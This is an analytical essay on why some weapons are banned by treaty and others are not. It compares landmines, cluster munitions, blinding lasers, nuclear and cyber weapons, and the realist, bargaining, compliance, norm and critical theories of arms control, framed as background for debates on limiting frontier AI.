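# State power and international bans: five weapons compared, and what they imply for frontier AI

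## The claim, and what counts as an international prohibition

Governments have banned particular weapons by agreement since 1868, when the St Petersburg Declaration outlawed explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Zagel, in *Researching the International Weapons Law*, counts it as the first formal agreement to ban the use of a weapon in war. Later treaties ban poison gas, germ weapons, anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. By contrast, nine states possess nuclear weapons, and no treaty bans cyber weapons, the software and techniques states use to disrupt or damage an opponent's computer systems.

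A common explanation for this pattern is that technologies powerful states depend on escape prohibition, while the weapons that do get banned are ones those states could spare. This matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments are now debating limits on these models and companies in the United States and China develop most of them. If powerful states never accept bans on what they depend on, a treaty that seriously restricts frontier AI looks unlikely. In law, "prohibition" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A prohibition, or ban, is a treaty rule that forbids the states it binds to use a technology, and often to make, hold or transfer it. Treaties can also set caps and conditions, which are binding limits but not bans.

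### Consent, exit and custom

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A state usually consents by signing the treaty and later ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead. Either way, it becomes a state party. A state that has only signed must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but that duty ends if it makes clear that it will not join.

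Adopting a treaty's text is separate from accepting it. By default, two-thirds of the states present and voting at an international conference can adopt a treaty. A text can therefore pass by a large majority without binding any of the states whose weapons it concerns.

States can also leave treaties, so keeping a powerful state in a ban requires its continued consent. Arms treaties commonly contain an exit clause with a notice period. Where a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Withdrawal ends a state's future duties but not those it incurred before leaving. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.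 The Toda Peace Institute's *Developing New Mechanisms for Disarmament* (2026) also records recent withdrawals from humanitarian treaties, including the one on cluster munitions.

A state that refuses to sign a treaty can still be bound by customary law, which consists of general practices that states follow because they accept them as law. A treaty rule can become custom and so bind states outside the treaty. This seldom works for weapons when a major power opposes a ban. If enough states object, the customary rule never forms, and if it does form, a state that objected all along stays exempt. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN's expert body on international law, sets strict conditions for this "persistent objector" status in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. The state must object while the rule is still forming, express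 its objection clearly to other states, and keep doing so.

Those conditions look demanding on paper, but a large foreign ministry can easily meet them. In the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2018), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declared that the new treaty banning nuclear weapons "will not be binding on our countries" and rejected any claim that it contributes to customary international law. However, the International Law Commission leaves open whether the exemption holds against peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which no state may depart. Objectors can also give in. The states that once resisted a twelve-mile territorial sea eventually accepted it as part of a wider bargain on the law of the sea.

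### Two ways to negotiate a ban

Most disarmament talks run by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus is a little weaker than unanimity. A decision passes when no state formally objects, so a government can let through a text it dislikes and put its reservations on the record. The practice gives agreements legitimacy and keeps militarily important states at the table, but it also leads to paralysis. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may vote under their own rules but have never adopted a decision that way, and the one that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without consensus, as Rauf (2026) reported in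 *The Bomb Wins Again*.

Small states can also block consensus. In March 2013 North Korea, Iran and Syria stopped the conference negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty from adopting it by consensus. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which passed it by 154 votes to 3. Ebo and Prizeman add that a lone objector may be giving cover to others who share its view, which makes it hard to tell who opposed a blocked decision.

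The consensus forum that matters most here is the UN *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980). It is a framework with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may add others later. Protocol I bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays. Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, Protocol IV (1995) bans lasers designed to blind permanently, and Protocol V (2003) deals with explosives left behind by wars. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars for the states that accept it. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), showed 128 parties in March 2025, including the United States, Russia and China, and 111 parties to the protocol on blinding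 lasers.

A majority of CCW parties can call a conference on a new protocol if it includes at least eighteen states. Adopting a protocol is harder because Article 8 requires states to do so "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research pointed out on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that neither Article 8 nor the rules of procedure contain the word "consensus". Some governments in 1980 opposed writing in a strict rule, and they accepted consensus that time only because the parties largely agreed on the text. Caughley accepted that new protocols need consensus but saw no legal reason to require it for every lesser decision.

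In practice, however, Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure in November 2024 unless the meeting restricted the participation of observers, so the CCW's annual meeting had to proceed informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Two years later the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed to American and Russian opposition.

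States that want a stronger text can start a breakaway process, in which governments that already favour a ban hold their own talks, usually with voting as a fallback. Canada started one on landmines after the CCW failed to agree on comprehensive measures, and Norway later led one on cluster munitions. Negotiators of the nuclear ban treaty worked under a General Assembly mandate, with rules that also allowed votes, and adopted the treaty in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. None of the nuclear-weapon states took part.

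A breakaway process avoids the veto but loses the states that would have used it. A consensus forum keeps those states but may produce only a weak agreement. For example, one draft protocol on cluster munitions that the CCW considered in 2011 would largely have banned only munitions more than thirty years old. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that flexible voting could work for some humanitarian rules, but that limits on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that possess them. If they are right, a breakaway treaty on a technology that a few states hold can express a judgement about it while doing little to reduce stockpiles.

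### Four outcomes

A weapon can end up in one of four legal positions. One is a ban that includes the major powers (the United States, Russia and China), which accept the same prohibition as everyone else. Blinding lasers are in this position because all three have joined the CCW protocol that bans them.

A ban that the United States, Russia and China have not joined binds only the states that have. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. It has over 160 parties, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), but none of the three major powers is among them. A 2008 treaty bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It has 112 parties, again including none of the three.

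Unequal limits forbid a weapon to most states while some holders keep it. Nuclear weapons are the example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament, and bars every other party from having nuclear weapons.

Cyber weapons are in the remaining position, where no binding limit applies to the weapon as such, although states may endorse voluntary norms about it.

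Landmines are banned for most states and under milder limits for the rest, because the major powers have accepted the CCW restrictions on them. Nuclear weapons also have a ban treaty that the major powers reject, but they are classed separately from landmines because their ban has not led holders to disarm. Many armies gave up their landmines under the Ottawa treaty, and its parties have destroyed millions. No state that now has nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, so the unequal treaty of 1968 still determines the legal status of existing weapons.

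### What it means to escape

"Escape" is the most ambiguous word in the claim. It can mean that no ban is adopted, or that a ban is adopted but powerful states stay outside it. Under the first meaning, the claim is hard to defend if even one major power depends on landmines or cluster munitions, because other states banned both. Under the second, it risks being trivial, since treaties bind only states that consent to them. The claim is informative only if it can be used to predict which bans a powerful state will refuse.

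The claim is that a major power that relies on a technology will not consent to a treaty forbidding it that technology, and that any ban other states make will not bind it. Reliance means how far a state's military plans or economy depend on the technology, given the available substitutes. Evidence of reliance has to come from war plans, deployments, budgets and alternatives, ideally from before the negotiations began. Inferring reliance from a refusal to sign would be circular and would make the claim impossible to disprove.

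Escaping a ban also does not free a state from all restraint. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons* lists general legal rules that govern every weapon, whether or not a treaty covers it: attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets and must not inflict needless suffering on soldiers. The International Court of Justice applied those rules to nuclear weapons in 1996, but could not decide whether using them would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Other restraint comes from stigma, voluntary norms or fear of retaliation. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the holders have accepted no general treaty ban on use. A legal ban does not guarantee good conduct, because parties sometimes break treaties. Evidence that a powerful state holds back voluntarily would therefore not refute the claim, but it would make the claim matter less.

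### Three versions of the claim

People who explain bans by power often slide between three statements that predict different things.

The possession version of the claim is that if powerful states possess a technology, it escapes bans. Chemical weapons are a counterexample. The United States and Russia had large stockpiles, and both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 parties by July 2024 according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. This version is therefore false as a universal rule, but it could still hold as a tendency if major powers are less likely to accept bans on weapons they have than on weapons they lack.

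In the few-holders version of the claim, technologies escape bans when only a few powerful or rich states possess them. Evidence against it would include a ban that those states accepted, or a finding that common weapons escape bans as often as rare ones. One complication is that states without a weapon give up nothing by banning it, so a rare weapon may be easy to outlaw by vote and hard to take from the states that hold it. The nuclear ban, which received 122 votes, fits this pattern.

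The exact statement above uses the reliance version of the claim, which is that technologies escape bans when powerful states rely on them. Under this version, a state can possess a weapon without relying on it, if it could easily replace it, and can rely heavily on a weapon that dozens of other states also have. The strongest evidence against the reliance version would be a major power ratifying a ban on a weapon that was central to its plans and had no adequate substitute. A major power refusing to ban a weapon it barely needs would be weaker evidence against it, showing only that other reasons, such as doubts about verification or worry about the precedent, also matter. The order of events matters too. A case supports the reliance version if the state stopped needing the weapon before agreeing to ban it, and counts against it if the state signed first and found substitutes afterwards.

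Nuclear weapons, the most obvious example, do not show which version is right, because every version predicts the result. The three major powers have them, few other states do, and all three powers rely on them in their defence plans. Weapons with only some of these features are better tests. Nearly every army had landmines when the campaign against them began, whereas very few had blinding lasers, and the major powers agreed to ban only the lasers.

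## What theories of arms control predict

Scholars disagree about why states ban some weapons and keep others. Of the five prominent explanations, only realism treats the needs of powerful states as the main cause. The other four are based on the difficulty of inspection, the modest demands of most treaties, moral pressure, and the way bans can serve the strongest armies.

### Realism

Realists explain state behaviour by the pursuit of security and power in a world with no government above states. They expect a state to limit its weapons only when it gives up little security or power by doing so. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argues that rivals hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on anything important, while states on good terms have little need of it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American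 think tank sceptical of arms control, cites Gray and argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

Realists also expect states to seek limits that hurt their rivals more than themselves. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims that governments bring to negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. It shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Realism therefore predicts that states with nuclear weapons will keep them and cooperate to stop other states from acquiring them.

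For the other weapons, realism, like the reliance version of the claim, predicts that major powers will accept bans on those they can do without and refuse bans on those they rely on, probably including cyber weapons.

Realism has trouble explaining agreements that removed useful weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles that both superpowers had deployed. A realist can correctly answer that each kept other missiles able to reach the same targets, but if any signed treaty can be reinterpreted as a small sacrifice, the theory rules nothing out. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) raise another objection in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Even a government that wants military superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so that desire alone cannot explain why rivals fail to make deals.

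### Bargaining

Coe and Vaynman start from the cost of arming. An arms race uses up money that two rivals could have divided between them, so some agreement should leave both better off. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals fail to agree, by letting inspectors in. The difficulty, they argue, is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating, and may learn where its bases are weak or how its leader's bodyguards work.

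In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm and state A watches. A can respond with an arms race, sanctions or an attack, which the model treats alike because each is costly and preserves A's power. An extension in the appendix shows that the main results hold when both sides can arm. A deal that depends on inspection must meet two requirements.

The *transparency requirement* is that secret cheating must not pay for B. Rearranged slightly from the original, it reads:

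(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × (N − P) − c

Here p is the chance that one secret attempt to arm succeeds, and d is the chance that A detects an attempt. S is the surplus, the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race. N is the value of B's position once it has the new weapon, P is the value of B's position if A punishes it, and c is the cost of the attempt. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. A successful attempt always ends the deal, because B reveals its new weapon to gain leverage, while a failed attempt ends it only if A detects it. The right side is B's expected gain.

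The *security requirement* is that inspection must not make A so strong that no division of the benefits satisfies both sides:

E + pN + (1 − p)R − c ≤ T

E is what A could get by exploiting what the inspectors learned. R is B's position without a deal, and T is the total value available. The terms after E add up to what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the two sides' alternatives add up to more than T, at least one of them will leave the deal.

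As an invented example, suppose T is 10. Without a deal, an arms race leaves A with 5 and B with 4.5, wasting 0.5. The new weapon would raise B's position to 7.5. Each attempt to build it has a one in four chance of success and costs 0.4. Without inspectors, A's satellites and spies detect 30 per cent of attempts. B's expected gain from cheating is then 0.25 × (7.5 − 4.5) − 0.4 = 0.35, and its expected loss is (0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75) × 0.5 = 0.24. B would therefore cheat, so a deal without inspectors fails.

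Suppose inspectors raise the detection rate to 90 per cent, learning little that is militarily useful in one case and a good deal in the other.

| Invented values, with 90 per cent detection | Inspectors learn little | Inspectors learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| A's position if it exploits what they learn (E) | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| B's position if A does so (P) | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| B's expected gain from secret cheating | 0.375 | 0.45 |
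| B's expected loss from secret cheating | 0.4625 | 0.4625 |
| B's value from expelling inspectors and arming | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Sum of the two sides' alternatives (must not exceed 10) | 9.95 | 10.25 |
| Can they make a deal? | Yes | No |

Secret cheating is not worthwhile in either case. The deal fails in the right-hand column because A would gain too much from breaking it. Lighter inspection would not help. If A's military gain grows in proportion to the added detection, inspection is safe for B only at detection rates up to about 52 per cent, but deters cheating only at 84 per cent or above.

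Coe and Vaynman test the model on several past negotiations. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards. They made no agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams while supporting plots against him.

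The most useful evidence comes from negotiations that failed and later succeeded. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. The first INF negotiations stalled over an American demand for "anytime anywhere" inspections, which American officials eventually decided they could not accept on their own territory. The final treaty used narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Agreement followed once monitoring improved, which suggests that worries about inspection were more than an excuse. The INF case is weaker evidence than the 1964 and 1972 talks, because the Soviet leadership also changed between the two rounds.

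The theory predicts that states will accept a cap on nuclear weapons more readily than a ban. Cheating on a limit of a hundred warheads changes the balance of power less than cheating on a limit of zero, so a cap needs less inspection. The theory also predicts that states will not agree to binding limits on cyber weapons, because cyber weapons, unlike warships, are small, hard to see and hard to tell from civilian products. Vaynman and Volpe later developed this point about dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses.

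Mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers are also easy to hide, but a few secret ones would rarely change who wins a war. Monitoring should therefore be a minor obstacle to banning them. If the major powers still refuse a mine ban, the model implies another cause. One possibility is that a ban would save them very little, because mines are cheap and rivals do not race to match them.

Norm theorists object that the model treats each state's preferences as fixed and includes only two adversaries. Campaigns against weapons try to change what governments want, and most states that join the resulting bans are not one another's military rivals. The model is therefore better suited to agreements between Washington and Moscow, or Washington and Beijing, than to a humanitarian treaty with more than a hundred parties.

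### Depth and compliance

States mostly keep the treaties they sign, but this may be because governments write the rules themselves and often choose ones that require little change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, rejecting many lawyers' conclusion that high compliance shows treaties work without much enforcement.

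The *depth* of a treaty is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty requires a state to give up more, so the state gains more by breaking it. Compliance lasts only if the expected punishment is at least as large as that gain, so deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. The transparency requirement in the Coe and Vaynman model follows the same logic, with loss of the deal as the punishment.

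Counting violations is therefore a poor test of a weapons ban. Perfect compliance with the ban on blinding lasers would show little if no army had planned to use them. Destroying millions of landmines is a deeper commitment only if the armies would otherwise have kept and used them. The theory predicts that bans on landmines and cluster munitions will hold in states with few enemies, and come under strain when a party starts to expect an invasion. It also predicts that the nuclear powers will neglect their duty to negotiate disarmament, because no one can punish them for doing so. In cyberspace, it predicts that states will either endorse rules that match what they already do or break rules that go further.

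Punishment is often weak even where a treaty provides for it. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that the US government is reluctant to act on rivals' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

According to Downs's *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, legal scholars of the "managerial school" argue that violations are few and that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant. They attribute most breaches to unclear rules or a lack of money and expertise, which advice and assistance can fix. This explanation is more plausible for a poor country clearing old minefields than for a nuclear power keeping its arsenal.

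A treaty's depth can also change after signature. A government may agree to ban a weapon it has no plans to use, then find decades later that the technology has become cheap and effective. Complying then means giving up much more than it did at first, so a treaty that is shallow today may still be worth having. Whether the treaty survives such a change is a better test of it than whether governments complied when they had no plans to use the weapon.

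### Norms

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages in a norm's life. During *emergence*, committed individuals and organisations persuade some governments to adopt it. A *cascade* begins after a tipping point, which they say rarely comes before a third of states have joined. Governments then join because they want to look legitimate, even without demand at home. In the final stage, *internalisation*, officials and soldiers follow the norm out of habit and training. Because motives differ between stages, a state may join a ban for reasons unrelated to those that started it.

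In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995), the political scientist Richard Price asked why states treat gas as illegitimate but accept explosives that kill as painfully. He doubts that the only reason is that gas has little military use. Governments renounced gas shells in 1899, before armies had much experience with them, and that ban gave critics a standard to appeal to when gas was used on a huge scale in the First World War. In his 1998 work on landmines, Price argues that campaigners extended an older rule against indiscriminate weapons to mines. This shifted the burden of justification from critics of mines to the governments that wanted to keep them.

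Nina Tannenwald makes a similar argument in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). American leaders did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War. The forces they were fighting had none, so fear of direct nuclear retaliation from them cannot explain the Americans' restraint. Tannenwald finds that a growing sense that nuclear weapons were unacceptable shaped the decisions. Later survey experiments have tested whether the public shares that view.

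Norm theory predicts that campaigns succeed most easily against weapons that visibly and directly injure defenceless people. Mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers fit this description, but cyber weapons mostly do not, because they often cause harm indirectly, through a chain of failing computers, and the attacker may be unknown. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, adds conditions that concern politics more than the weapon: uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, ample resources and strategic partnerships.

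Norm theorists also expect a ban to affect states that reject it. Considine describes how supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hoped to stigmatise nuclear weapons and pressure nuclear-armed states and their allies. In *Naming and Praising*, Margarita Petrova argues that a norm can take off partly because great powers oppose it. In the mine and cluster campaigns, NGOs and a few leading governments built momentum while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. If Petrova is right, a ban can succeed without the major powers joining, and should be judged by whether they later use, make or sell less of the weapon.

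Realists can plausibly explain restraint by self-interest rather than norms. American commanders often doubted that nuclear weapons would achieve much in Korea or Vietnam, and presidents worried about escalation with the Soviet Union or China and about setting a precedent. In the Second World War, fear of retaliation in kind discouraged the use of gas in Europe. Explaining restraint by a norm is also circular if the restraint is the only evidence for the norm. Price and Tannenwald partly avoid this problem by studying what officials said while deciding, but leaders may use moral language for decisions they made on other grounds. The clearest evidence for a norm would be a government giving up a weapon that its own military advisers considered useful and safe to use.

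### Critical theories

Critical scholars grant that moral campaigns can produce treaties but ask whom the treaties serve. Neil Cooper argues that campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions stigmatize a few weapons while the wider arms trade continues with less scrutiny. A rich army can give up old mines, keep its precision bombs and aircraft, and claim to fight humanely. Condemning one weapon can also help sell its replacement. In 2003, for example, the Boston Globe reported on efforts by Textron, an American manufacturer, to make a "more humane" cluster bomb.

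This theory predicts that the text of a ban will serve the interests of technologically advanced armies. Treaties on mines and cluster munitions would exempt sophisticated versions, and a laser ban would cover blinding weapons but allow other military lasers. Nuclear rules would make established powers' arsenals look legitimate and newcomers' look criminal. Cyber norms would protect what leading states value most and leave room for their own cyber operations.

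Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, rejects both this account and the realist claim that only militarily useless weapons get banned. "Immanent critique" means judging people by standards they already profess. Armies say they protect civilians, and NGOs used that promise to question particular weapons and bring military decisions into public debate. Petrova argues that the resulting treaties restrained American policy and weakened its legitimacy. If so, campaigners won restraint that the strongest army had not offered, although they left the basic laws of war unchanged.

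Realists can accept much of Cooper's description, since they also expect powerful states to protect their preferred weapons. They disagree with Cooper over whether this makes the bans harmful. A farmer who avoids a mine injury benefits whatever happens to sales of fighter aircraft. Cooper's argument is strongest when it shows that a ban increased the use or acceptance of other weapons. Showing only that other weapons survived is not enough, because any ban short of general disarmament leaves some weapons untouched.

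### Predictions for the five weapons

Nuclear and cyber weapons are poor tests of the five theories, as they are of the three versions of the claim. The behavior of major powers that have not joined the mine and cluster munition treaties is more informative, as is the scope of the laser ban. The entries below are derived from each theory's general argument, and some of its proponents might word them differently.

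| Theory | Landmines and cluster munitions | Blinding lasers | Nuclear weapons | Cyber weapons | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Major powers that need them stay out; states that can spare them join | Major powers join because they lose little | Holders keep their arsenals and restrict others | No ban | A major power gives up a weapon central to its plans that it cannot replace |
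| Bargaining | Monitoring is a minor obstacle, but a deal saves rivals little | A ban is possible without inspections | Caps that rivals can check safely; no verified ban | No binding limit, because cheating is hard to detect | Rivals refuse a limit that they could check safely and that would save both a lot |
| Depth and compliance | Parties comply while they feel safe; some leave when threatened | Near-perfect compliance that shows little | Holders neglect their duty to disarm | Rules match existing conduct, or states break them | States keep costly promises without any threat of punishment |
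| Norms | Bans spread without the major powers, which then use these weapons less | Revulsion leads to a ban that lasts even if the lasers become useful | Non-use continues and stigma grows, but holders disarm slowly if at all | Weak norms, because the harm is indirect | Major powers outside a ban do not change their conduct |
| Critical | Bans exempt advanced versions and leave air power alone | The ban covers only lasers built to blind | Rules make established arsenals look legitimate | Norms favour the states with the strongest cyber forces | A ban removes a weapon that the strongest armies prefer |

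## Landmines and cluster munitions, banned without the largest military powers

Landmines and cluster munitions keep killing people after a war ends. A farmer or a child may step on a mine decades later. Cluster munitions release small bombs called submunitions, and those that fail to explode remain in fields and gardens. For each weapon, governments first tried the CCW, achieved little there, and then wrote a ban outside it.

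### The weak rules of 1996

By the early 1990s mines were maiming thousands of civilians a year in countries such as Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British charity that clears mines, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. France then asked for a conference to tighten the CCW's protocol on mines, and in May 1996 the parties adopted an amended version.

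The amended protocol lets armies keep anti-personnel mines that meet certain conditions. Each mine must contain enough metal for an ordinary detector to find it. Mines laid outside a fenced and guarded minefield must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in ten may fail to do so. They must also have a back-up feature that disables them, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Governments could postpone the costlier requirements for up to nine years.

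Russia, China, India and Pakistan held large stocks of simple mines and resisted paying to replace them, and the CCW could not act without their agreement. Campaigners also complained that the rules encouraged armies to buy newer mines. Rich armies could afford self-destructing mines more easily than poor armies could, an advantage the critical theorists would expect in rules that the major powers accepted.

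### The Ottawa process

In October 1996 Canada hosted some fifty governments that supported a ban on landmines. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austrian diplomats wrote the first draft. Governments had to endorse the goal of a complete ban before they could take full part in the final talks, which made it harder for opponents to weaken the text. A two-thirds majority could settle disagreements. Campaigners attended the talks throughout. Opponents of nuclear weapons and of autonomous weapons have since tried to copy the method.

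In 1994 President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, but in January 1997 his government chose to seek a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could block it. That effort stalled, and American diplomats joined the Ottawa process only in August, weeks before the final negotiation in Oslo. They asked for an exception for Korea, a narrower definition of a banned mine, a delay before the main duties took effect, easier withdrawal in wartime, and stronger verification.

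Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the North Korean border, and Pentagon planners counted on mines to slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. Other delegations feared that if they granted an exception for Korea, every state with a hostile neighbour would ask for one. The campaign's slogan was "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes", and the final treaty does not allow reservations, the written exemptions that states often attach when they join.

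The definition mattered because of American weapons called mixed systems. Soldiers can clear anti-tank mines by hand, so air-dropped dispensers such as Gator scatter anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank mines to keep those soldiers away. The United States wanted the treaty to count these anti-personnel mines as anti-handling devices, the permitted fuses that set off an anti-tank mine when someone tampers with it. Critics replied that a rich army could then keep its anti-personnel mines by packing them in the same container as anti-tank mines.

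A state must give six months' notice to leave the treaty, and if it is at war when the six months run out, it must stay in until the war ends. The United States wanted to be able to leave sooner if its supreme interests were at stake. Most delegations thought a ban that a government could drop when fighting began would protect nobody.

American diplomats withdrew their proposals on 17 September 1997 for lack of support, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day. In December 122 states signed it in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999. Parties must immediately stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). ICBL-CMC is the joint body of the campaigns against the two weapons and publishes an annual monitoring report on each. The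 three major powers stayed out, as did India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas. Britain, France and Germany all ratified in 1998.

The treaty has no routine inspections. Parties report on themselves and can ask one another for explanations. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that monitoring matters little for a weapon that seldom decides wars. The American requests that did most to prevent a deal were about the mines themselves, so doubts about cheating do not explain why the United States refused to join.

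It is less clear that the United States relied on these mines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that they needed them in Korea. But in April 1996 fifteen retired officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the 1991 Gulf War, told Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that American forces have since used anti-personnel mines in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. This evidence suggests that, except for the mixed systems, which it could not readily replace, Washington refused to give up a weapon it seldom used. Russia and China had a more obvious military reason to refuse, since they had long land borders and huge stocks.

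### The Oslo process on cluster munitions

In the last three days of its 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel fired most of the several million submunitions it used there. When the CCW's parties met that November, they could not agree even to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. Norway announced its own talks, and in February 2007, 46 governments promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin.

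The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons. They must destroy their stocks within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and most of the states on Russia's western border stayed out. Britain, France and Germany, which had also joined the landmine ban, had all ratified by 2010.

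In April 2008, before the Dublin conference opened, Richard Kidd, who ran the State Department office for clearing leftover weapons, wrote that cluster munitions supplied up to half of the indirect fire available to some ground units. He also wrote that American forces could not fight as their doctrine required without the option of using them. This is the kind of prior evidence needed to support the reliance version of the claim, and the United States did not join the ban, as that version predicts.

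*What counts as a cluster munition.* The treaty's definition leaves out some weapons that release submunitions. To qualify, a weapon must meet five conditions together:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and attack a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that disables it if that mechanism fails.

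The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS pass the test. Each is an artillery shell that releases two sensor-guided warheads against armoured vehicles. Few armies can afford such shells, so the exclusion supports the critical theorists' prediction that bans exempt the sophisticated versions of a weapon. The drafters reply that harm to civilians comes from scattering large numbers of unguided bomblets, some of which fail to explode, and that a shell with two guided warheads causes little of that harm.

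The exclusion also did not cover several advanced weapons. Textron's "more humane" cluster bomb is banned because it releases forty small warheads. Britain had hoped to keep the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct fuse and, according to its makers, a failure rate of about one per cent. Norwegian People's Aid, a clearance organisation, studied M85 strikes in Lebanon and put the real rate nearer ten per cent. During the Dublin conference the prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave up the M85 along with the rest of Britain's cluster munitions, although the Ministry of Defence had argued for keeping it.

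Brown's decision comes close to the evidence norm theorists need, which is a government giving up a weapon its own military considered useful. But Britain expected to fight its larger wars beside American forces that still had cluster munitions, so it gave up less than a state that would have to fight alone.

Britain, Germany, Canada, Japan and Australia wanted to be sure that their soldiers would not break the law by serving alongside Americans. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows parties to take part in joint operations with states that might use the weapons. Their own troops may not use cluster munitions, or expressly request them when the choice of munition is exclusively theirs. In return, parties must encourage other states to join the treaty and discourage them from using the weapons. Many campaigners considered this clause the treaty's worst flaw, but it probably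 also brought in several American allies that would otherwise have refused to join.

### The failed compromise of 2011

After the Oslo process succeeded, the United States returned to the CCW with a milder proposal. The 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that had a safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate of no more than one per cent. Governments would have had up to twelve years to phase out newer munitions without a safeguard. Russia, China, India and Israel, which together with the United States held most of the world's cluster munitions, were willing to work from such a text.

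About fifty states, most of them parties to the 2008 treaty, blocked the protocol in November 2011. Supporters argued that a modest rule for the largest holders would remove more weapons than a strict rule they ignored. Opponents answered that no treaty on the laws of war had ever offered weaker protection than an earlier one, and that the protocol would legally permit governments to keep using newer munitions with safeguards like the M85's.

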